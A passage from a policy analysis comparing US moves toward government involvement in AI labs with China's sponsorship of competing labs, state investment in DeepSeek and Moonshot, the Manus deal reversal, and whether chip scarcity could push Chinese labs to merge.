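David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected on the morning of June 5 that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He feared that the United States could beat China and still end up with a Chinese-style social credit system. The administration he had served already owned part of Intel. His objection is strongest against a government that owns large voting stakes and also regulates AI, buys it and uses it for surveillance. It is weaker against a 5% stake with no votes, though officials might still go easy on a company the government partly owned.

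Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, has argued since his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should generally be able to try new technologies without asking officials first. Public ownership would be hard to reconcile with that principle, because an entrepreneur with a rival model might need a licence from the same government that would lose money if the model succeeded.

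Neither side is asking for a merger. Sanders wants the public to own part of each large company, while Schneier and his co-authors would add a competitor. Sacks and Thierer want little government involvement. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, was also talking about ownership when he warned other executives that "we're going to be nationalized". Still, Sanders's fund could become a step towards a merger if it gained voting control of several labs.

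### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026. The accord covers all five American frontier labs and the main supplier of their chips. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the matter, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

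These promises resemble the rules for company accounts that Congress passed in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Listed companies must test their financial controls, have an independent auditor and keep an audit committee on the board. Thousands of competitors follow those rules and remain separate, and the labs could do the same. The big difference is that executives who certify false accounts can go to prison, while a lab that breaks the accord risks only bad publicity and an angry president.

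The accord could bring the labs a little closer together if they adopted common safety standards or hired the same auditor. An auditor who inspected several labs would know which had the weakest controls. But auditors normally have to keep each client's secrets, and these promises don't require the labs to share chips or methods.

Trump's other, equally mild request for cooperation was a June 2 executive order that asked AI companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. Officials who review every lab's models learn a lot about the whole industry, but each lab still decides what to train next.

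At the signing of the accord, Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). If the Force is meant to oversee the accord, it will check promises that separate companies made about their own conduct.

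The appointment does not give Clayton legal power over the labs. A president can ask such a body to coordinate the agencies that test, buy and license AI, and can give it access to intelligence. But Clayton could not order two labs to combine unless Congress gave him the power. If it did, he might make a merger easier to organise, because one official would already be dealing with every lab.

### Who the national champions are

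On November 15, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen American companies as AI "national champions". *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026) says the Journal expected Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to be among them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was to announce the list, possibly within a week.

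The next day the Commerce Department announced that it had approved 33 consortia of companies to sell American AI abroad under what it now calls the American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, and several lead more than one, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake are among the leaders.

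This may well be what the Journal's sources meant. The timing fits, and Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* took the expected benefits of the champion label from the export programme's website. But IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese report from November 17, treated the champions list as a separate plan. Two days later, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) still described Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as reportedly about to be named. So by November 19 the government had carried out its export plan, but a list of "national champions" had still only been reported in the press.

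The programme's official rules add to the confusion. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) uses "National Champion Enterprise" for a foreign company that supplies the main hardware or the AI model in a package for its own country. The commerce secretary can allow a foreign company to fill this role in exceptional cases.

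Each consortium has to offer a package with five layers: hardware, data systems, AI models, security and finished applications. A consortium therefore joins companies that do different jobs. Salesforce's package, for example, runs on Salesforce's own cloud system and uses models from both Salesforce and other companies. A consortium can have any number of members and needs no particular legal form. Two frontier labs don't need to combine, and a single lab can join several consortia.

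Approved groups get help selling abroad. American diplomats present their packages to foreign buyers as a "menu", and officials give priority to their applications for export licences and federal finance. The International Trade Administration does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale, and it can still help companies outside the programme. Applicants can also ask for federal equity investments to support their exports, so the programme might eventually add to the government's shareholdings.

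On the day of the announcement, the Commerce Department also issued a rule that requires licences for sending advanced chips to foreign data centres that might supply a lot of computing power to companies in restricted countries, IT之家 reports. The rule made faster licences more valuable. Companies that depend on these licences have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials who issue them, which is a modest form of soft nationalization that affects many companies at once.

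Suppose a foreign health ministry wants an AI system for its hospitals. It could compare a package built on OpenAI's models with one built on Anthropic's, and the two groups would have to compete on price and quality even though American officials were promoting both. With a single champion, the ministry could take the one American offer or turn to a Chinese company. Washington wants an American company to win the contract and does not much mind which, so it gains from having several to offer.

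The rules also allow for many national champions, because officials do not rank proposals against each other and are supposed to approve every one that serves the national interest. Groups of companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), so the first 33 approvals are about two-fifths of the total. On November 30 the department will begin taking applications from groups that form for a single deal and don't need to offer all five layers.

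A long list can still hurt companies that are not on it. If licences were slow, a lab outside every approved group might lose foreign customers to a lab inside one. But this advantage shrinks as the list grows, just as a DX rating is worth less when every lab has one. Officials could use this programme to create a single champion only by removing almost every other company from the list and refusing those companies the licences they need.

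## How China has sponsored competing AI companies

China began naming AI champions in 2017, nine years before Washington planned its own list, and it too chose several at once. That November, at a meeting to start work on the national AI plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology named four companies to build "open innovation platforms", according to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*. Newspapers called the companies the "national team".

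### The national team

The ministry assigned each company a field, according to the South China Morning Post's *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’*. Baidu was given self-driving cars; Alibaba's cloud business, "city brains", which manage things like traffic; Tencent, medical images; and iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, voice technology. The ministry added SenseTime in 2018 and ten more companies in August 2019. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) lists all fifteen, with the share of each that state bodies owned in December 2024.

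| Company | Year | Field | State-owned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 2017 | Smart cities | 0 |
| Baidu | 2017 | Self-driving vehicles | 0 |
| Tencent | 2017 | Medical imaging | 0 |
| iFlytek | 2017 | Voice | 13.25% |
| SenseTime | 2018 | Intelligent vision | 0 |
| Yitu | 2019 | Visual computing | 23.72% |
| Megvii | 2019 | Visual perception | 0 |
| Hikvision | 2019 | Video perception | 41.6% |
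| Huawei | 2019 | Basic software and hardware | 0 |
| Ping An | 2019 | Financial inclusion | 13.43% |
| JD.com | 2019 | Supply chains | 0 |
| Mininglamp | 2019 | Marketing | 0 |
| Qihoo 360 | 2019 | Security | 0.56% |
| TAL Education | 2019 | Education | 0 |
| Xiaomi | 2019 | Home automation | 0 |

Being named to the national AI team gave companies access to public places and data, according to DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019). Baidu got space to test its cars, Alibaba got access to city infrastructure, and Tencent got public medical data. iFlytek got access to the courts and worked with judges in Shanghai on a case-handling system. Members also helped regulators write technical standards. In return, they had to share software and data with smaller companies and send the ministry an annual report.

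No company received sole rights to its assigned field, and the companies did not keep to their fields for long. DigiChina found that by November 2019 many members were competing in each other's fields. The ministry had made this likely by letting applicants propose their own fields. Five of the fifteen companies ended up teaching computers to interpret images or video.

Other parts of the government backed their own choice of companies. In March 2017 the national planning agency had launched a shared computing cluster and database led by Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek and CloudWalk. Synced (2018) reported that the project's goals included better image and speech recognition, so it overlapped with the fields that the science ministry later assigned to SenseTime and iFlytek. According to South China Morning Post's *China to boost its ‘national team’*, the industry ministry planned to support up to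 three companies in each of 17 areas of AI, so as many as 51 companies could be chosen, with rivals in every area.

No company on the team had been assigned general-purpose language models, which then made most of the assignments irrelevant. A single model can write code, summarise a patient's records and answer a driver's questions, so Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent now sell competing versions of the same product.

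Membership in the team was also a poor predictor of which labs would lead. Of China's nine leading labs in late 2026, only Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi had been members, and Xiaomi had joined to work on home automation. The other five were ByteDance, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, though the last three did not yet exist in 2019.

### Goals from Beijing, money from the provinces

The central government mostly sets goals. Its "AI Plus" programme calls for new AI devices and agents to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, national leaders also urged local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure faster. Local officials can meet such goals with any lab's models.

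Provinces and cities provide much of the help. By early 2019, at least two regional governments had each promised 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion) for AI, according to CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). Such promises can shrink before anyone spends the money, but each was larger than the national AI fund Beijing set up in 2025. Cheng and Lim describe local governments offering subsidies, tax breaks and grants, and sometimes enforcing rules less strictly in new industries. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

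*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) reports that more than thirty provincial governments are backing rival companies. Some even back companies based in other provinces. Officials in Anhui, where iFlytek has its headquarters, said they were investing in AI to compete with other regions. A successful lab brings taxes and jobs, and local leaders can take credit for finding the next DeepSeek. A city therefore has a reason to fund its own lab even if the country already has plenty.

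Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu account for nearly 80% of the generative AI tools that companies have registered with the government, according to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. Many other provinces may have gained little from their spending on AI, although this count leaves out other possible results, such as data centres and automated factories.

Some local governments that sponsor AI companies would also probably oppose a merger. If Beijing combined Shanghai-based MiniMax with a lab in Hangzhou, Shanghai officials might lose tax revenue and a company they had spent years supporting. The central government could overrule them, but it would probably have to offer them something in return.

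### Small stakes in many companies

The state owns little of the fifteen companies on the national team. Cheng and Lim put its average share at 6.17%, and Hikvision accounts for almost half of that. Ten of the companies had no state-owned shares.

The Chinese state can influence a company through a small stake. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, bought into iFlytek and held about 12% of it by 2021. It nominates a director to a committee that advises iFlytek's board on strategy, large investments and research, but it promised not to increase its stake unless iFlytek's controlling shareholders agreed. A fund under China's internet regulator owns stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. Such stakes, known as golden shares, are often only 1%, but they can come with a veto over investments and senior appointments.

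Cheng and Lim think Beijing keeps its stakes small because companies make decisions faster and attract less suspicion from foreign governments when officials aren't in charge. Small stakes also let officials influence several competitors at once without running any of them.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from the third phase of the "Big Fund", which the government had created to build up the chip industry. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that the fund invests across the whole AI supply chain, from chip design to applications. She sees its planned investment in DeepSeek as part of that effort. If DeepSeek adapts its models to Huawei's chips, developers who use those models have a reason to buy the chips. The investment can therefore pay off even if DeepSeek never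 beats Alibaba or Moonshot.

The fund is small for such a broad task. Estimates of Chinese spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone range from under $40 billion, for the main cloud companies, to $98 billion, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. DeepSeek is the only frontier lab Zhang names among the fund's investments, so the fund alone is weak evidence that Beijing spreads its money across rival labs.

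Figures for all state-linked investors are better evidence. These investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to data from the research company PitchBook, reported by Fortune. Fortune lists two rounds among the large state-backed deals: Moonshot's $700 million round in January 2026 and a reported $717 million round at its rival StepFun.

PitchBook's count includes chip companies and many small start-ups as well as labs, and it does not show how much of the money came from the state. Private investors had also become more cautious. Chinese AI companies raised $23.3 billion in 2021 but only about $10 billion to $11 billion a year from 2024, so state investors may partly have been replacing private money.

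Private companies also invest in competing AI labs. Alibaba has reportedly invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, sometimes paying partly in credit for its own cloud service. All three compete with Alibaba's Qwen models.

### Price cuts and new competitors

In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% for business customers, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut theirs within days. After such a cut, a company has to sell a hundred times as much to earn the same revenue. ByteDance could pay for this with its advertising income, but a start-up would have to ask its investors for more money. A price war therefore removes labs without a rich parent company, which aren't always the labs with the worst models. Lin writes that the 2024 cuts hurt middle-sized companies most.

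Prices were still falling two years later, when DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%. Chang (2026) writes in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that labs were competing hard on price even as they trained much larger models. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), against $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both models scored the same on the Artificial Analysis index.

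Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software, and Beijing subsidises their access to models. General chatbots and text models earn little in China, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, so the labs increasingly depend on foreign customers for growth. Some labs might have closed without the subsidies and foreign sales.

Market forces had driven out few companies by 2025. Trivium China counted 971 registered tools that claimed to be "large models" and saw no sign yet of consolidation. Lin puts the number of Chinese AI companies at 5,100. Most of these companies are far from the frontier, and many registered tools are versions of someone else's model. Teleamazonas' July 2026 guide to the main competitors, *Los principales actores de la inteligencia artificial en China*, includes eight of China's nine leading labs.

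Companies from other industries have also begun developing AI models, according to The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. They include the video game maker miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food delivery company Meituan. An American equivalent would be Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all deciding to train their own large language models from scratch.

Open-weight models make it easier for competitors to catch up. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, Alibaba improved Qwen's coding within about a week, according to Advisor Perspectives' *China’s AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies* (2025). A year later, Moonshot published the much larger Kimi K3, and Alibaba quickly followed with a preview of Qwen3.8, as Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported. Alibaba's stake in Moonshot does not seem to have slowed either company.

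Supporters of an American merger hope it would let researchers use each other's discoveries. Chinese labs already get part of that benefit by publishing their models. They cannot share chips, their scarcest resource, in the same way.

### Managed pluralism or a market that Beijing follows

Haiqing Yu, who studies China's digital economy, thinks the state has arranged this competition. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) sums up the system with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The stage includes electricity, data centres, chips and trained people. Since 2022, for example, a national programme has moved computing to western provinces with cheap land and power. State-linked cloud companies and data centres favour Chinese chips, which guarantees some demand for them. Companies compete on terms that officials have set, and Yu calls the result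 "managed pluralism".

Lin, a former CIA analyst, argues that market forces have driven China's progress in AI as much as the state has, and that the two often conflict. In his account, Beijing cannot fully control the price wars, the poaching of researchers or the rivalry between provinces. It waits for winners to emerge and then builds closer ties with them. DeepSeek avoided outside investors for years and received state money only after it became famous.

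Zhang and her co-author Alex Yang take a position between these two. In Sinica Podcast's *China as a Platform State, with Angela Zhang and Alex Yang*, they compare Beijing to a platform company, such as Apple, that builds an arena for others instead of picking winners. The government attracts companies with subsidies, makes rules for how they deal with each other, and restricts their exit, as with its 2026 order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up.

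These writers all accept that private companies do most of the AI work and compete fiercely. They disagree over how much of that competition the Chinese government caused and how easily the government could change it.

Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, examined more than 6,000 official records of generative AI models, up to November 2025. Private companies dominated throughout. Among state-owned companies, Inspur had filed seven models, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Universities mostly built specialised tools, such as a model for civil engineers. These findings fit Lin's account, but Yu would also expect private companies to build the models. The records cannot settle the disagreement because they do not show who paid for a model or supplied the chips. Qian also found that local governments had influenced where AI companies gather by competing to offer them money.

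The timing of state support would be more revealing, because the state is helping to create the field if money and chips usually reach labs before they succeed, and following the market if they usually come afterwards. DeepSeek received its state funding afterwards. But Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* attributes the success of DeepSeek and five other Hangzhou companies partly to decades of support from provincial, city and district governments. Both accounts could be right about DeepSeek, because governments can help a city's technology industry without choosing a particular lab. Researchers could test this across more companies by using PitchBook's deal data to check whether state investors joined each company's first funding round or a later one.

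The evidence is mixed on whether Beijing can make companies act against their own wishes. DeepSeek's 75% price cut came about a year after the government began a campaign against excessive competition, which supports Lin. Alibaba's experience points the other way. In 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Ten days later, regulators stopped a $37 billion share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and they later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. Beijing seems much better at stopping one company than at changing how thousands of companies set their prices. An order to merge two named labs would be more like the action against Ant.

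Whether local governments rescue labs that run out of money or let them close would help show whether the state or the market determines how many labs there are. The clearest sign of a deliberate policy would be regulators blocking a merger to keep two labs as rivals. For now, Yu better explains where the labs get their power, chips and staff, while Lin better explains why DeepSeek rose and most of the national team did not.

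### Why Beijing might want rivals

Beijing's reasons for supporting so many competitors mostly have to be inferred. One is insurance against any single lab failing. If each of five labs had an independent 30% chance of making an important discovery in a given year, there would be an 83% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.7⁵). The real benefit is smaller because the labs face the same chip shortage and often use similar methods. Still, most of the labs that led in 2026 came from outside the national team, so officials have good reason to doubt that they can predict which labs will succeed.

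Competition also keeps prices low. The AI Plus targets depend on factories, schools and hospitals being able to afford AI. A single lab could charge them more, and regulators would find it hard to judge a fair price without a competitor's prices for comparison. But labs with little profit have less to spend on research that takes years to pay off. Lin sees the campaign against excessive competition as an admission that the price wars had begun to harm innovation.

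Beijing may also want to avoid creating another private company that is too strong to govern. If one lab ran the models in every ministry and hospital, officials could not easily punish it without disrupting their own services. With several labs, they could switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Anthropic with OpenAI. As early as 2019, DigiChina thought common standards for the national team could help prevent one company from dominating. This concern applies less to a merged lab under state control, where the main danger would be losing researchers and speed.

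Having several labs also limits the damage from foreign sanctions. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named on it. The listing did not cover Moonshot or DeepSeek. If China merged its labs, a single listing could cover them all, although American controls on advanced chips already affect every lab in China.

The shortage of chips is the strongest reason for Beijing to move away from sponsoring competing companies. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) criticises China's inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies, but expects private competition and state support together to keep the country at least a close second to the United States. Suppose eight labs have 50,000 advanced chips each. If the next important model needs 40,000, all eight can try to build it, and Beijing benefits from the extra attempts. If it needs 200,000,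 none of them can, even though they have 400,000 in total.

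## China's moves toward consolidation since 2025

Since 2025, Beijing has warned against wasteful competition, let state investors put far more money into a few labs, and tightened its control over technology that might leave the country. It does not seem to have merged the labs or given one of them the others' chips, though either step could solve the chip problem. News coverage in English and Chinese up to November 2026 does not appear to describe any official plan to merge frontier labs or pool their compute, but officials could have an unpublished plan.

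### The warning against disorderly competition

In August 2025 Zhang Kailin, an official at China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI. Zhang mainly meant that each province should build on its own strengths instead of copying its neighbours, Fortune reported. President Xi Jinping had criticised excessive local investment in AI a month earlier, and officials did not want to repeat the glut of factories that had pushed down electric car prices.

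Zhang did not say which part of the industry had too much investment. Data centres were the most likely target, since Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in the western deserts alone. At the same briefing, the agency promised more support for private "dark horses", meaning unexpected successes like DeepSeek. This suggests that the agency wanted more labs and did not intend to merge them. If provinces followed the advice, some might stop funding weak local labs, which would slowly reduce the number of labs without any mergers.

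Market forces were already reducing the number of competitive Chinese AI developers. Exame's *Setor de IA na China caminha para consolidação, diz JPMorgan* (2026) reports JPMorgan's estimate that the number with the skill and money to compete for the lead had fallen from over 200 to fewer than ten. Most of the others dropped out without being acquired. The takeovers that 新浪网's *谁会成为中国AI产业整合的第一批买方？* (2026) lists as the start of AI consolidation were small, and none involved a frontier lab. In the largest with a stated price, a software company paid 364 million yuan (about $54 million) for a smaller one.

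### State money for Moonshot and DeepSeek

In May 2026 Moonshot gained several state investors, including China Mobile and funds from Beijing and Shanghai. Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, called this one of the clearest signs that the "national team" was consolidating around a few champions. The article appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper, so the government was presumably comfortable with that description. But the venture arm of Meituan, a private company, led Moonshot's funding round.

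Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Cheng that state investors bring labs computing power and data as well as money. China Mobile runs a large cloud business, and a lab short of chips might value a reliable supply of computing power from it more than the money.

DeepSeek had never taken outside money before June 2026. It then raised two rounds within five months.

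| | Round one (June 2026) | Round two (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Value of the company afterwards | About 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | About 2% | About 27% |
| Largest outside investors | Tencent, 10 billion yuan; battery maker CATL, 5 billion | Tencent and CATL, 10 billion yuan each |
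| Votes for outside investors | Only the national AI fund | None, according to press reports |

These figures come from press reports, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them. The company's official registration lists the second-round investors but not the total they paid, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) points out.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, himself put about 20 billion yuan into the company's first funding round, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Many people had expected the state's chip fund to lead the round instead. The national AI fund invested about $150 million, far less than it had first planned, Mint reported. Most outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes and agreed not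 to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed its shares sooner.

The national AI fund got better terms. It invested directly, kept its votes and can sell at any time, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which adds that Reuters could not verify the details. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) treats the vote as the most important part of the deal. But the fund's stake is only about 0.25%, from an investment of about 1 billion yuan in a company valued at 400 billion. Unless the fund also negotiated a veto, like the golden shares the state holds in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent, Liang can ignore its vote. CIW puts his control at about 84%, while Mint reports that he held nearly 90% before the round.

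The 27% for the second round is the state investors' share of the new money, not of DeepSeek. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) takes the figure from The Information. All the second-round investors together hold 17.265% of the company through a single partnership, according to 郑 (2026) in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. If the state investors own 27% of that partnership, they hold about 4.7% of DeepSeek, and their stake carries no votes.

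The true figure may be somewhat higher, because 东方财富网 lists the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT among the industrial investors although both have large state shareholders. The national AI fund added only about 1 billion yuan, so most of the increase came from state-controlled businesses such as China Mobile, China Telecom, the broker Citic Securities and the insurer China Life. The registry cannot show whether their managers were following orders or wanted a share of a famous company before it went public.

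DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai, 郑 reports. The listing needs regulators' approval, and they could ask for changes in return, so officials may gain more influence over the lab. Still, the two funding rounds concentrated money in DeepSeek and left it under its founder, Liang. They also gave him less reason to merge with anyone, since he can now pay for a great deal of computing power himself.

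### Controls on companies, models and data

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research for its user. Its founders started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for about $2.5 billion, including $500 million to keep its staff. Some officials in Beijing disliked the sale but seemed to have few ways to stop it, according to Mint's *How Meta’s newest acquisition target got around worries*.

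On April 27, 2026, the Chinese planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment banned a foreign purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》國家發改委：依法依規對外資收購Manus項目作出禁止投資決定*. It was the first such case that regulators had made public. State television objected that Manus had moved its main business, people and technology abroad in stages and then sold them, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》發改委禁外資收購Manus，央視：禁的是企業「洗澡式出海」不合規做法*.

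By then Manus's staff had moved into Meta's offices in Singapore and its investors had received their money. Meta nevertheless cut Manus off from its data in June, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. In August Manus said it would become independent again (Zhang, 2026, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*). It then raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, both of which have invested in DeepSeek, according to UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped*.

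The order tightened control by separating two companies, and Manus was not a frontier lab, since its product ran on models from Anthropic and others. The case shows that Beijing can reverse a completed sale. Two Chinese labs therefore probably could not merge against its wishes, but forcing two unwilling labs to merge would take different powers.

The order may also have removed an obstacle to later mergers. Many Chinese technology companies belong to holding companies registered abroad, usually so that foreigners can invest, but Chinese regulators can reorganise a lab more easily if its parent company is Chinese. After the Manus case, Moonshot and StepFun began considering a move to Chinese registration, which takes six to twelve months, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*.

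In the summer of 2026, the commerce ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. Officials asked whether the limits should cover open-weight models. They also discussed making the theft of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups, according to Mint, which relayed a Reuters report. The report describes no decision.

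Limits of this kind would tighten control over every lab but hurt some more than others. ByteDance could withstand losing its foreign customers, but Zhipu and Moonshot might struggle. If the rules also kept out foreign investors, those two labs would have to rely more on state money. A policy meant to keep technology in China could therefore reduce the number of labs.

Beijing has gone further with data. It set up China National Data Group, a company under the central body that supervises state enterprises, with backing from state phone companies and power utilities. The group is supposed to bring together data that regions and industries now keep separate, and to sell access to it, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. This centralises data the labs need without merging the labs themselves. If the group sells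 to everyone, a small lab could train on the same hospital or factory records as Alibaba. The group could also favour one lab if officials let it refuse the others.

China's nearest thing to an official pool of computing power is the national computing network, which Beijing was already building in 2024 and which includes both public and private data centres, according to RAND. The five-year plan that began in 2026 calls for more coordination of AI computing through this network, according to 陳 (2026), in *新華社解析中國AI最新趨勢*. China already had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips each. A lab could use the network to rent idle chips in another province, but labs would still train their models separately.

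### Mergers that Beijing did arrange

In 2000 the Chinese government split its train-making company in two, hoping that competition would improve both halves. By 2014 the two companies, CNR and CSR, were undercutting each other for contracts abroad. The government merged them into CRRC in 2015. CNR shareholders received 1.1 CSR shares per share, and CSR took the new name.

One state body controlled both CNR and CSR, which made almost every step of the merger easier. It could appoint cooperative managers and vote for the merger on both sides. It also had little reason to fight over the price. If the state owns 60% of two companies and one overpays for the other by 10 billion yuan, the state loses 6 billion as a shareholder in the buyer and gains 6 billion as a shareholder in the seller. If it owned only 5% of the seller, it would get back just half a billion. The private shareholders in CNR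 and CSR still had to approve the exchange, but they could not have arranged a different merger without the state.

Common ownership does not guarantee a merger. In February 2025 the carmakers Dongfeng and Changan announced that their state-owned parents were planning to reorganise, and many observers expected a merger. In June the government made Changan's car business a separate central state company instead.

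A chip merger also failed. In May 2025 Hygon, which designs processors, announced a plan to absorb Sugon, which builds servers and supercomputers. Sugon already owned about 28% of Hygon, and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences controlled Sugon. The companies also made different products, so they had fewer to cut than two rivals would have. They called off the merger that December because market conditions had changed.

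The carmakers FAW and GAC began considering some form of integration in 2026 under government pressure, according to Xataka (2026). FAW belongs to the central government and GAC to a local government in Guangdong province, so the two owners have to bargain over taxes, jobs and control. The companies may start by buying stakes in each other. Another idea is for FAW's joint venture with Toyota to take over GAC's, putting both under one management. Toyota would have to agree, since it owns half of each venture. This case is closer to the labs' situation than the CRRC merger is, because no single owner can vote for both sides and a foreign shareholder is involved.

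### Joining DeepSeek to Alibaba's lab

A merger could happen only if Liang agreed to it or lost control of DeepSeek. State investors cannot outvote him, and money might not tempt him. 郑 cites an October ranking that put his fortune at 280 billion yuan, the seventh largest in China, and he has told investors that he cares about AGI more than short-term profit. Regulators could pressure him by delaying the Shanghai listing or the supply of chips. If he resigned in protest, they might get the company without the person most responsible for its success.

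Alibaba would have to separate the team that makes its Qwen models from its cloud business, which would raise the same problems as taking DeepMind out of Google. Alibaba is registered in the Cayman Islands and has shareholders in New York and Hong Kong, who could sue if it gave Qwen away.

The two would then need a common parent. Alibaba could buy DeepSeek, but after the Manus order officials might not want a company registered abroad to own China's best-known lab. A new Chinese company could instead issue shares to both sides. If officials valued Qwen at the same 615.5 billion yuan as DeepSeek, Alibaba would get half the new company, and Liang and his investors would split the other half. Those investors include Tencent, one of Alibaba's main competitors, which has put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek over the two rounds.

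The government could do all this more easily if it first bought a controlling stake in each lab, but that would be expensive, and Liang could still refuse to sell. It could also pass a law or pressure both companies, as it did with Ant, but making two competing research teams work well together is harder than stopping Ant's share sale.

### Will scarce chips force the labs together?

The best argument that China will merge its labs starts from how fast training runs grow. Suppose China has 400,000 advanced chips and a frontier model needs 50,000, so eight labs can each train one. If the supply doubles every year while the number needed quadruples, China will have enough chips for four labs after one year, two after two years and one after three. The other labs could not solve this by spending more, because American export controls and the limits of Chinese factories restrict how many chips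 anyone can buy.

Serving customers also takes chips away from training. Chinese models processed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸AI大模型服務 揮別價格戰* (2026). The average price of using a model in the first eight months of 2026 was almost double that of late 2025. The study behind these figures, by a government research institute and other bodies, attributes the increase to a shortage of computing power for the most capable models. DeepSeek reportedly doubled the size of its second funding round partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive.

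A planning agency that already dislikes duplication would see it as wasteful for several labs to train similar models on scarce chips. The state owns phone companies with large data centres. One of them, China Mobile, has invested in both Moonshot and DeepSeek, and officials could tell it to reserve its chips for a joint model. Each lab would then have to either join that project or fall behind.

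Opponents of a merger can reply that it creates no chips, and that labs that need more for a few months can rent them or take turns. If two labs have 100,000 chips each and a training run needs 200,000 for two months, each could lend its chips to the other for two months, and both could train a model within four. They would have to trust each other to keep to the schedule, but a cloud company could manage it for them.

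Chips from different makers are also hard to combine. DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026), while other labs may have built their training software around Nvidia's. A merged lab with 200,000 chips might therefore have to train on two separate clusters of 100,000.

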